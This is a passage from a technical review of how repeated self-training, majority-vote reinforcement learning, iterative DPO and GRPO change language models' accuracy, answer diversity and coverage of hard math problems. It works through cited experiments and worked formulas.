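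Whether hard problems disappear also depends on the difficulty of the task and the number of attempts. The problems most easily lost are those a model solves only once in hundreds of attempts, and a model that already solves 53% of GSM8K per attempt probably has few of them there. Song and colleagues' standard set-up also draws 128 responses per problem. With that many, a problem with a 1% success rate gets at least one correct solution in 72% of rounds, compared with 8% for eight attempts. Their result with the answer key is reassuring for a fairly easy benchmark and heavy sampling, but it may not hold for competition problems and small samples.

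Restarting from the base model also gives some protection, because damage to a rare skill can then persist only through the data. If each round instead continues from the latest weights, damage could build up. Song and colleagues don't say which they did when they describe their algorithm. None of these studies clearly tests the riskiest combination, which is hard problems, few attempts and weights carried over from round to round. An answer key may not be enough protection in that case, since coverage at 256 attempts fell in Yue and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs even though they had one.

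### Majority votes lock in wrong answers

When no answer key exists, developers often use a majority vote over the model's own answers. This works when the right answer is the most common one, even if the model gives it less than half the time. When a wrong answer is more common, the vote rejects every right answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed training that rewards the majority answer instead of the correct one. Under the ideal KL-penalized update, each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^β. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 30% and various other answers 25%. With β = 3, one update raises the probability of that wrong answer to 94% and cuts that of the right answer to 3%. A second update cuts the right answer to 0.16%.

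According to the theorem, if the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability, the model ends up always giving the answer it favoured at the start. As when solutions are checked against an answer key, the ideal update preserves the relative proportions of the solutions that lead to that answer.

Experiments on single problems are mostly consistent with this. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a reward for confidence instead of a vote. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. It switched from a wrong answer to the right one twice, and from right to wrong once.

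Problems with a stable wrong answer occur in practice. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined repeated attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed about 18%. On some of the problems it often failed, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so a majority vote would mark that answer as correct.

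When He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a large problem set, training by majority vote at first matched or beat training with an answer key on three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the model's agreement with its own majority kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

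### How collapse spreads between problems

In the most extreme cases, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. If its answers to each problem instead moved towards that problem's initial majority answer, training would bring the model to the accuracy of its initial majority votes, which is usually higher than its single-attempt accuracy. He et al. found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

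Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains both facts by parameters that the problems share. His model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of answering + on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i affects only problem i, while v shifts every problem towards the same answer, as a general preference for a certain number or format might. The constant λ sets the strength of this shared effect, and v resembles the shared bias in Schaul and colleagues' two-task bandit.

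With three votes per problem, the average push on a problem's log-odds is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of answering +. The push is positive if p is above 50% and negative if it is below, so each problem moves towards its current majority. If half the problems lean towards + and half lean equally strongly towards −, their pushes on v cancel out.

Random sampling upsets this balance. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.6 and the other half p = 0.4, and a small chance shift in v moves them to about 0.65 and 0.45. The pushes are now +0.068 and −0.025. Their sum is positive, so v moves further in the same direction. If the problems had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the same shift in log-odds would move them to about 0.92 and 0.12, and the pushes of about +0.06 and −0.08 would reverse the shift. In this model, a shared shift grows while the answer probabilities lie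 between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks outside that range.

The outcome is therefore a race. Each u_i learns only from its own problem, which supplies 1/N of the training signal, while v learns from all of them. With more problems, each one takes longer to become confident, and the shared shift has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, approximately

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²·G), with G = ln(0.096/F₀)

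where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, F₀ is the size of F at the start, and 0.096 is its maximum. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, F₀ is about 0.058 and G is about 0.51. Simulations put the numerator at about 2.6, so for λ = 0.1 the formula gives a critical number of about 510. The simulated runs had their transition at about 536. Well above that number, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level. Well below it, accuracy stayed near 80%.

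Shared parameters can also protect a model. If becoming more confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, the problems leave the vulnerable range sooner. In the simulations, this effect prevented collapse at every size tested when it was strong enough. In language models too, training on one problem can improve answers to others. He and colleagues trained their model separately on six problems where wrong answers received most of the reward, and in each case its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But direct training had also corrected the answers to those two problems, so they were unusually favourable examples.

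Peize Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one set-up, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Ding then built a version of the network in which the shared shift cancels out, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. With a strong shared bias added back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared shift caused the collapse in these networks.

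Predicting collapse in advance was harder. Simulations based on measurements of the network before reward training matched the usual outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The measurements did help rank the runs by risk. For one network, the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The experiments included no pretrained language models, so the critical number for a real training run is unknown.

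Rewarding the Transformer for using both answers equally often stopped it from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance. It had learned a different rule that balanced the two answers but was unrelated to the sums.

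## What repeated rounds of DPO do to range and variety

Filtered self-training discards a model's wrong answers, while DPO pairs each one with a right answer to the same problem and trains on both. This gives hard problems a larger share of the data than filtering does. But after several rounds of DPO, models answer each problem in fewer ways, and there is little evidence that they can solve problems they couldn't solve before.

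### The objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. For a problem x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimizes

L = −log σ(m)

m = β·[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the version that started the round. The margin m measures how far the model has moved from the reference towards the right answer and away from the wrong one.

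*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives this loss from the ideal KL-penalized update, which multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the problem. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels the constant and leaves m. Here β is the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which is the reverse of its effect in the earlier formulas.

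Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β·σ(−m)·[∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracketed term raises the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as this ratio grows. With β = 0.3, the factor falls to 0.33 once the ratio has grown tenfold, and to 0.11 once it has grown a thousandfold.

However, the factor never reaches zero. *VPO* (2024) points out that the loss on a single pair keeps pushing the margin up without limit, which weakens the pull towards the reference model. With human preferences, some people may counter this push by preferring the other answer, but an answer key always favors the right one. Iterative versions often also replace the reference with the latest model after each round. That resets m to 0 and the factor to 0.5, so the loss no longer ties the model to its original mix of answers.

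### Which problems supply pairs

Since each pair needs one right and one wrong answer, a problem with a success rate of p can supply a pair from N attempts with probability

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

| Success rate | 5 attempts | 8 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 8% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 57% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 57% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 8% | 39% |

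The number of attempts determines how many mastered and unsolved problems drop out. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports having to skip roughly half of the problems in each batch during math training.

Suppose each qualifying problem supplies one pair. Of the four example problems, with success rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the hardest then supplies 3.5% of the pairs if the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and 12% if it makes 50. In filtered self-training, the hardest problem supplies 0.7% of the solutions regardless of the number of attempts. If the DPO loop uses every possible pair instead of one per problem, a problem's share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its success rate, and the hardest problem supplies about 2%.

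DPO has a built-in way to correct declines on easy problems but not on hard ones. If the model starts to slip on a problem it has mastered, it produces wrong answers, and the problem returns to the training data. An unsolved problem stays out of the data even if the model gets worse at it, and can return only if practice on other problems helps the model solve it.

Such help seems to stop after a few rounds. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that over five iterations, with eight samples per problem, coverage of 7,500 MATH problems rose from 37% to 47%, 53% and 56%, then stayed at 56% because the remaining problems were too hard.

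### Five rounds, three recipes

Wu, Li and Liu (2025) ran the most detailed study of repeated rounds, *Progress or Regress?* They trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on four datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and MBPP (short Python exercises). The first round was ordinary fine-tuning on each dataset's own solutions. In each later round, they had the latest model write 50 answers per problem, sorted the answers into correct and incorrect using an answer key, and continued training from that model's weights.

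The table shows GSM8K accuracy after the first round and at the best later round for filtered self-training, iterative DPO, and a recipe that alternated between the two.

| Model | First round | Filtered self-training | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |

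DPO added 4 to 8 points on CommonsenseQA and 2 to 5 on MBPP. On MATH, the hardest dataset for these models, it never did better than filtered self-training. DPO's best accuracies were 6.6% for LLaMA-2, 15.3% for Mistral and 15.7% for LLaMA-3, compared with 8.1%, 15.4% and 18.7% for filtered self-training. Across all datasets and recipes, accuracy generally levelled off or fell after four or five rounds.

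Wu and colleagues suggest using DPO or the alternating recipe if more than half of the model's sampled answers are right after the first round, and filtered self-training otherwise. (They call this fraction "correct answer coverage", but it measures accuracy, not the share of problems solved at least once.) The rule matches the best recipe in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception is Mistral on MATH, where the alternating recipe did best although only 14% of the sampled answers were right. They present the rule as preliminary, and they derived it from the same 12 results.

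### Were the newly solved problems new?

To find out where the extra accuracy came from, Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that a later Mistral model solved and the first-round model did not, when each gave only its most likely answer. They then let the first-round model try those problems up to 64 times, and it solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to select right answers it could already produce, which is sharpening.

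This is good evidence for three of the four datasets. In the fourth, CommonsenseQA, each question has five options, so lucky guesses could explain the result. The test also measures only gains, so it would not detect problems that the first model solved occasionally and the later model never solves.

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) partly tested whether repeated DPO reduces the range of problems a model can solve. They ran six rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 50 attempts. This share stayed roughly flat, while single-attempt accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 points on MATH. On GSM8K the share was already about 97%, which left little room for change. On MATH it was about 60%, so a large loss should have been visible.

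A small loss might have gone undetected, because fifty attempts are too few to track problems that a model solves once in several hundred tries. Those are the problems that Yue and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs put at risk. None of these studies includes a comparable test, at 256 or 1,024 attempts, across repeated rounds of DPO.

### Fewer ways of answering

The evidence for narrowing within a problem is stronger. After each round, Wu and colleagues drew 50 outputs per problem from the Mistral models and measured their variety in three ways:

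- distinct n-grams, the share of short word sequences that are unique;
- semantic distance, one minus the average similarity of the outputs' sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning;
- distinct equations, the share of equations that are unique, for GSM8K only.

All three fell over the rounds under all three recipes. DPO kept slightly more semantic variety than filtered self-training.

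Measuring right and wrong answers separately rules out the possibility that variety fell only because the model made fewer mistakes. But two of the measures are flawed for right answers, because they divide the number of unique items by the total, and that ratio tends to fall as the number of answers grows. A model that gets 35 right answers out of 50 instead of 20 will repeat itself more, even if its mix of methods is the same. Semantic distance averages over pairs of answers, so it doesn't have this problem, and it fell too. The ratios also fell among wrong answers, even though the shrinking number of those answers would tend to raise them.

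DPO favours the more common of two correct methods because the loop chooses it more often. In the earlier model, every answer has its own score, and the two correct methods have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. A DPO step on one pair raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount, and leaves all the others unchanged. If the loop picks each pair's correct answer at random from the model's samples, it picks the common method three times as often, so that method's score rises three times as fast at first. The factor σ(−m) slows this rise once the common method is well ahead of the wrong answers, but the next round's new reference model resets the factor.

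*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the dependence on sampling more generally. Its version of the DPO objective weights each pair of answers by the product of their sampling frequencies. A rare right answer therefore has little influence on training, even when the model gets credit for it.

The loss of variety was worst on easy problems. Qin and colleagues sorted problems by how often the model solved them in 50 attempts. Among right answers, variety fell by 43.8% on problems the model solved at least 80% of the time and by 19.7% on those it solved less than 20% of the time. Among wrong answers, it fell by 53.4% and 25.0%, respectively. So the problems most likely to lose variety are not the ones most likely to drop out of the data.

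In plain iterative DPO, the variety of right answers fell further with 50 samples per problem than with 10. This may be partly because DPO trains on pairs of right and wrong answers, so a problem is used only if its samples include both. A problem with a success rate of 0.9 meets this condition 65% of the time with 10 samples and almost always with 50. Drawing more samples therefore adds more of the easy problems on which variety falls fastest.

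### Transfer to harder problems

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to other material by giving the Mistral models trained on GSM8K algebra problems from MATH. Filtered self-training and the alternating recipe lowered overall accuracy on these problems as the rounds went on, while DPO raised it.

Under every recipe, though, the gap between easy and hard levels widened. The gap was measured as the difference in accuracy between levels 1 and 5, divided by the accuracy on level 1. A wider gap shows that easy problems benefited more, which is narrowing in relative terms. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that DPO improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 8% to 9% on level 5, the gap would grow from 0.80 to 0.82 although the model had improved on both.

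Wu and colleagues also ran the alternating recipe on a larger model, LLaMA-2-70B, for five rounds of GSM8K. Accuracy peaked and then declined after the fourth round, and the variety of its solutions fell, as with the smaller models. But its accuracy on MATH improved, whereas Mistral-7B's had fallen under the same recipe. The researchers conjecture that larger models generalize better during self-improvement. One run isn't enough to tell whether the cause was size or another difference, such as the training method they used for the large model, which updates only a small set of added weights.

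### A DPO step that raised pass@10

In one study, DPO seemed to increase variety. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Li and Lu, 2024) added a DPO step to each round of filtered self-training. After training on preference pairs, the model wrote solutions for the next round of fine-tuning, which restarted from the original base model and also included the human-written solutions.

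Wang and colleagues examined the first DPO step on Flan-T5-Large, a model with about 770 million parameters. Pass@1 on GSM8K barely changed, but pass@10 rose clearly, and the model produced a larger number of distinct correct solutions to the training problems. They take this as a sign that DPO encourages solutions that are both good and diverse.

But pass@10 can rise without more variety. If the success rate on a problem rises from 3% to 6%, pass@1 gains three points and pass@10 gains 20, from 26% to 46%, even if every correct solution uses the same method. A model that solves more problems also produces more distinct solutions in total. Pass@1 was also measured on the single most likely answer and pass@10 on random samples, so DPO could have improved the samples without changing many of the top answers.

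The study shows that one DPO step can widen the range of problems a weak model solves in a few attempts. With three new solutions per problem, the full method reached 37.4% on GSM8K, compared with 35.6% for plain self-training and 30.8% for training on the human-written solutions alone. With ten new solutions per problem, the full method reached 40.0%.

Two features of the design may have helped preserve variety. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate solutions before both steps, which kept repeated versions of a common method from filling the data. They also restarted each round from the base model, which limits how far narrowing can build up. Wu and colleagues did not restart from the base model in their runs.

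### When the preferred answer loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer drops by 1 and that of the wrong answer drops by 4. With β = 0.3, the margin rises by 0.9 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34, even though the right answer has only 37% of its former probability.

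DPO can make the right answer in a pair less likely along with the wrong one, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes it as a shift of probability to unintended outputs. If every answer had its own score, training on a single pair couldn't cause this, because the step would raise the right answer directly. But in a language model, two solutions to the same problem may differ in only one line, so changes that make the wrong one less likely can make the right one less likely too.

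A related problem, the squeezing effect, arises when training lowers the probability of text that was already unlikely. For example, a wrong solution might reach a point where three next words are possible, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and continue with the third. Lowering the log-probability of that word by gradient descent, with a step size of 1, changes the three scores by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. The new probabilities are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second word loses almost a third of its probability even though it was not part of the pair, and the most likely word gains more probability than the rejected word loses.

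If the right solution shared the same preceding text, raising the probability of its next word would cancel these side effects on the other words. But once the two solutions diverge, nothing cancels the side effects of lowering the probability of the wrong solution's next word. DPO can therefore concentrate probability on the model's most likely continuations through its rejected answers as well as its preferred ones.

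Repeated rounds offer some protection against displacement. If the probability goes to new wrong answers, the model will produce them in the next round, and the loop can use them as rejected answers. Training on a fixed set of pairs lacks this correction.

A common safeguard is to add a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Qin and colleagues weighted this term equally with the DPO loss, but variety still fell in their plain version. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding it when the model regularly generated new answers. In their runs, the probability of preferred answers had not fallen much in the first place.

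### Choosing pairs for variety

If random sampling favours the common method, a loop can choose its preference pairs differently. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes only how the pairs are chosen and keeps the DPO loss as it is. For each prompt, it takes the responses above a reward threshold and prefers the one that differs most from the model's other responses, then takes those below a threshold and rejects the one that differs least.

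Suppose a model gives five right answers to a geometry problem, four using coordinates and one using a diagram. A random choice would pick the diagram answer one time in five, while this method would probably pick it every time. Rejecting a typical wrong answer may also reduce the squeezing effect, because typical wrong answers are usually more probable than odd ones. The risk is that a right answer may be unusual because its reasoning is bad.

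When Qin and colleagues chose answers for variety alone, accuracy could suffer, probably because the selection included low-quality outliers. Their method, DIVE, first pools the model's answers from all the rounds so far. To avoid such outliers, it removes answers whose sentence embeddings are extreme, then builds a varied set by repeatedly adding the answer that increases variety most. Each problem supplies at most five pairs.

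The table compares plain iterative DPO with DIVE at 50 samples per problem, using each method's most accurate round. Both variety measures cover only correct answers.

| Dataset and method | Distinct n-grams | Semantic distance | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, plain | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
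| MATH, DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Variety rose by more than 40% on GSM8K and by 13% to 20% on MATH, without lowering single-attempt accuracy. It also rose on measures not used for selection, including the number of distinct chains of equations, so the model was probably doing more than rewording its solutions.

Despite the extra variety, DIVE solved slightly fewer problems than plain DPO on both datasets when given 50 attempts. Repeated training can apparently remove or restore ways of solving a problem with little effect on how many problems the model solves. For someone who wants only correct answers to this kind of problem, DIVE's main benefit would have to come from later training or from new problems where a second method is useful, and the experiments tested neither.

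Qin and colleagues grew a pool of answers from 10 to 60 per problem in two ways, by keeping every round's samples and by drawing fresh ones. Keeping the old samples gave more variety and took 60 samples per problem in total, compared with 210 for fresh sampling. Once a method has become rare, finding it again takes many samples from the current model.

### Newer models and continuous updating

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and a few large rounds. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a large set of math problems and varied how often they updated the model that writes the answers to the latest weights, from never (offline DPO) to after every training step (online DPO). Accuracy is the average over 50 attempts per problem.

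| Training | Math500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 28.8% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 33.6% |

Fresh answers clearly helped, but answers 100 steps old worked about as well as new ones, and DPO worked about as well as GRPO. The differences among the last four rows are mostly within the margin of error.

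Narrowing also looked similar under both algorithms. The average entropy of the next word fell sharply in every run that used fresh answers. It did not appear to fall in offline DPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured it there on answers from the starting model, so they could have missed a decline. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably keep it stable. Entropy fell less on open-ended instructions, which a reward model scored on a continuous scale. The researchers did not report pass@k, so we can't tell from their results whether the model also lost the ability to solve some problems.

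How much variety DPO removes also depends on the model's earlier training. Karouzos and colleagues measured the semantic variety of final answers at each stage of training for two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Both versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the version trained to write long reasoning, fine-tuning on the output of two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed only another 4 percentage points. In the version trained to answer directly, fine-tuning on data from more sources removed 38%, and DPO removed another 23 points.

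DPO slightly increased the variety of answers from the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on three math and coding tasks, and from the direct version on GSM8K. These models had one DPO stage, using pairs that developers had prepared in advance, so repeated training on a model's own answers can't explain the losses in Olmo 3. Those losses do show that a small drop during DPO can mean the model had little variety left before that stage.

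## Does reinforcement learning lose hard problems or never learn them?

Reinforcement learning does both. A model never learns a problem if all its attempts during training are wrong, because it then has no success to reinforce. It loses a problem that it could sometimes solve before training but can't afterwards. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of failure in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set, then gave the original and the trained model 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from other benchmarks.

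| | Solved after training | Not solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before training | 559 | 152 |
| Not solved before training | 38 | 227 |

The trained model lost four times as many problems as it gained. But the original model had also failed most of the problems that the trained model failed.

### Problems that give no signal

When every rollout in a GRPO group is wrong, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no direct effect on that update. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured how long problems stay in this state. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. Zhu and Han then trained the model with GRPO on the full set for 1,200 steps, with eight rollouts per problem.

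At the start, the model solved about 2% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts. That share rose to about 24% within 300 to 400 steps and then stopped rising. At the end of the run, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the problems.

These problems occasionally gave the model a signal. With 128 problems per step, the run went through the training set about 77 times. At the starting rate of 2.2%, an average problem among the 147 would produce a group with a correct rollout less than twice in the whole run.

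Much of the early improvement probably came from practice on other problems. Zhu and Han's separate test set included 22 problems that the model had also failed on all 64 attempts. The model never trained on these problems, yet its first-attempt accuracy on them rose from 0.6% to 23.9%. This improvement was at least as large as on the 147 training problems, where the model needed eight attempts to reach a similar figure. The sample is small, but the result is the kind of transfer that the curriculum view depends on. The plateau on the training problems shows that this transfer eventually stopped.

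Some of the gains may come from the model learning to write shorter solutions. A tight length limit makes problems look harder than they are, and *POPE* reports that such problems are easy to learn because the model only has to be more concise. Zhu and Han limited responses to 8,192 tokens during training, so some of the 147 problems may have looked hard for this reason.

The share of problems without a signal depends heavily on the problem set. It was 7% in Zhu and Han's set. In *POPE*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the *DAPO* training problems when given 32 attempts at each, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt.

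### Mixing easy problems with hard ones

If practice on easy problems carries over, adding them to the training set should help with hard ones. *POPE* tested this with 256 hard problems, each of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on either the hard problems alone or a mixture of hard and easy ones. One mixture included 256 easy problems, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time.

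| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

The easy problems raised the model's score on AIME 2025 but held back its progress on the hard set. With the mixture, the share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts at first rose faster than in training on hard problems alone, but it levelled off at a lower value. When the researchers used even easier problems in the mixture, which the model initially solved about 60% of the time, it learned to solve even fewer of the hard ones.

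Dilution could account for part of this, because hard problems made up only about a fifth of the largest mixture and the model practised them less often. But dilution alone should slow progress, not stop it at a lower level. The researchers attribute the lower plateau to ray interference. In Schaul and colleagues' two-task model of it, performance on the weaker task eventually recovers, so a much longer run might have closed the gap.

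None of these runs made the model worse at the hard problems than it had been before training. Even in the largest mixture, pass@16 more than tripled. The model trained on that mixture solved about as many hard problems within 16 attempts as the one trained on the smaller mixture, but much less reliably. The easy problems limited what the model learned but did not erase anything it could already do.

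The researchers also trained the model on a single hard problem. It often earned no reward until it happened to succeed once, and after that it learned quickly. They then added an easy problem whose text was either very similar or very dissimilar to the hard problem's, as measured by sentence embeddings. The model had the same starting success rate on both easy problems. When trained with the dissimilar one, it mastered the easy problem but stagnated on the hard one.

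*POPE* reports in its main text that adding the similar problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, but in a figure caption that learning took many more steps than with the hard problem alone. Because these accounts conflict, the experiment is better evidence that unrelated practice can hurt than that related practice helps.

### Which problems does a model lose?

A model is most likely to lose problems that it can solve, but only rarely. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with three different random seeds and sorted 3,000 problems into four classes by the original model's success rate. The last column gives the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer.

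| Class | Original success rate | Original pass@256 | All eight rollouts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved easily | above 60% | nearly 100% | below 0.1% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | nearly 100% | 0.1% to 43% |
| Boundary | about 0.2% to 10% | 40% to nearly 100% | 43% to 98% |
| Out of reach | below about 0.2% | at most 40% | above 98% |

In the boundary class, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points, and the trained models lost an average of 654 problems that the original model had solved. Zhou reports the change in coverage only for this class, but expects little change in the easy and out-of-reach classes. The model keeps producing correct rollouts on easy problems, and it solved almost none of the out-of-reach problems to begin with. The trained models still found hardly any correct solutions to them.

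Zhou used one set of samples from the original model to assign the classes and a separate set to measure its coverage. With a single set, some losses would appear by chance, because the trained model would often seem to have lost a problem that the original model had solved once by luck.

However, Zhou's counts are inconsistent, because the trained models can't have lost 654 problems in the boundary class but only 201 across all four classes. Zhou doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the loss is uncertain. On a separate test set of competition problems, pass@256 fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%, while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%.

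Zhou's explanation uses a deliberately extreme model in which training raises every success rate above some threshold to 100% and lowers every rate below it to 0%. With a threshold of 10%, a problem that started at 2% loses 2 points of pass@1 but more than 99 points of pass@256. Average accuracy can therefore rise while coverage falls, as in the earlier example with four problems.

### How training on one problem can damage another

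A rare solution can lose probability even when the model isn't training on that problem. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe the effect of a single small training step. If the model trains on a solution y to problem x, the log-probability of a solution y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

η · A · K

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two solutions' log-probabilities. Its sign works like that of the cosine in the two-task model of Schaul and colleagues, so with a negative K, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely.

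If one such step lowers the log-probability of y′ by 0.03, the solution keeps 97% of its probability. After a hundred similar steps, it keeps only 5%. GRPO can't correct the decline until the model samples a correct solution to x′, which becomes less likely with every step.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They report that average accuracy on four benchmarks rose throughout training, while pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Over the same period, the models being trained assigned less and less probability to correct solutions that the original model had written. Between pairs of checkpoints from the same run, larger declines in these probabilities accompanied larger drops in pass@128.

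This is a correlation, and both quantities could get worse as training goes on without one causing the other. A model can also stop writing the original model's solutions because it has switched to a different correct method. Measuring the success rate on each problem would distinguish this from losing the ability to solve the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that, where correct solutions are rare, training strengthens the model's most likely answers even when they are wrong. GRPO can do this only indirectly, because a wrong rollout never gets a positive advantage when rewards are 0 or 1. A wrong answer can still gain probability through updates on other problems, or when training makes a competing answer less likely.

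### When more training can't raise coverage

Yuan and colleagues argue that falling coverage is a sign of too much training and doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unable to teach new problems. Their argument starts from the small number of rollouts. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and pass@256 is

1 − (7/8)^256

which differs from 100% by only about one part in 10^15. Further training can make the model more reliable on this problem, but it has almost no room left to raise pass@256.

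Raising a success rate p by a tiny amount raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 256, the factor is 256 when p is 0 and about 4 × 10^−13 when p is 1/8. So only problems with no correct rollout can add much to coverage. Updates on the other problems still concentrate probability on the model's most likely solutions and disturb the parameters that rare solutions depend on.

A problem with one correct rollout in eight may have a true success rate above or below 12.5%. To allow for this, Yuan and colleagues treat every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, update on the observed rollouts, and average the factor over the resulting distribution. The average is about 8.7 for a group with no correct rollouts, 0.27 for a group with one, and less than 0.01 for groups with more. By this measure, 97% of the potential gain lies in all-wrong groups. On a very hard problem set,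 where most success rates are close to zero, a single correct rollout would more often be due to luck, and the problem would have more room for improvement.

A model can also get every rollout in a group wrong on a problem it can solve. If its pass@256 on such a problem is 99%, a group of eight rollouts will still be all wrong 87% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues found that the share of groups with seven or eight correct rollouts grew from 16% to 64% over the run. The table shows the average effect on two of the harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Minerva.

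| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Coverage fell by 4.5 points in the first five epochs, while accuracy was rising quickly. It fell another 4.6 points in the last 15 epochs, while accuracy barely improved. Stopping after the first five would therefore have prevented only about half the loss of coverage, while giving up almost no accuracy.

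Zhou's results also support stopping early. One run stopped after 300 steps had the same first-attempt accuracy as a run of 1,000 steps, but its pass@256 in the boundary class fell by 16 points, compared with 39 for the longer run.

### Did the model learn any new problems?

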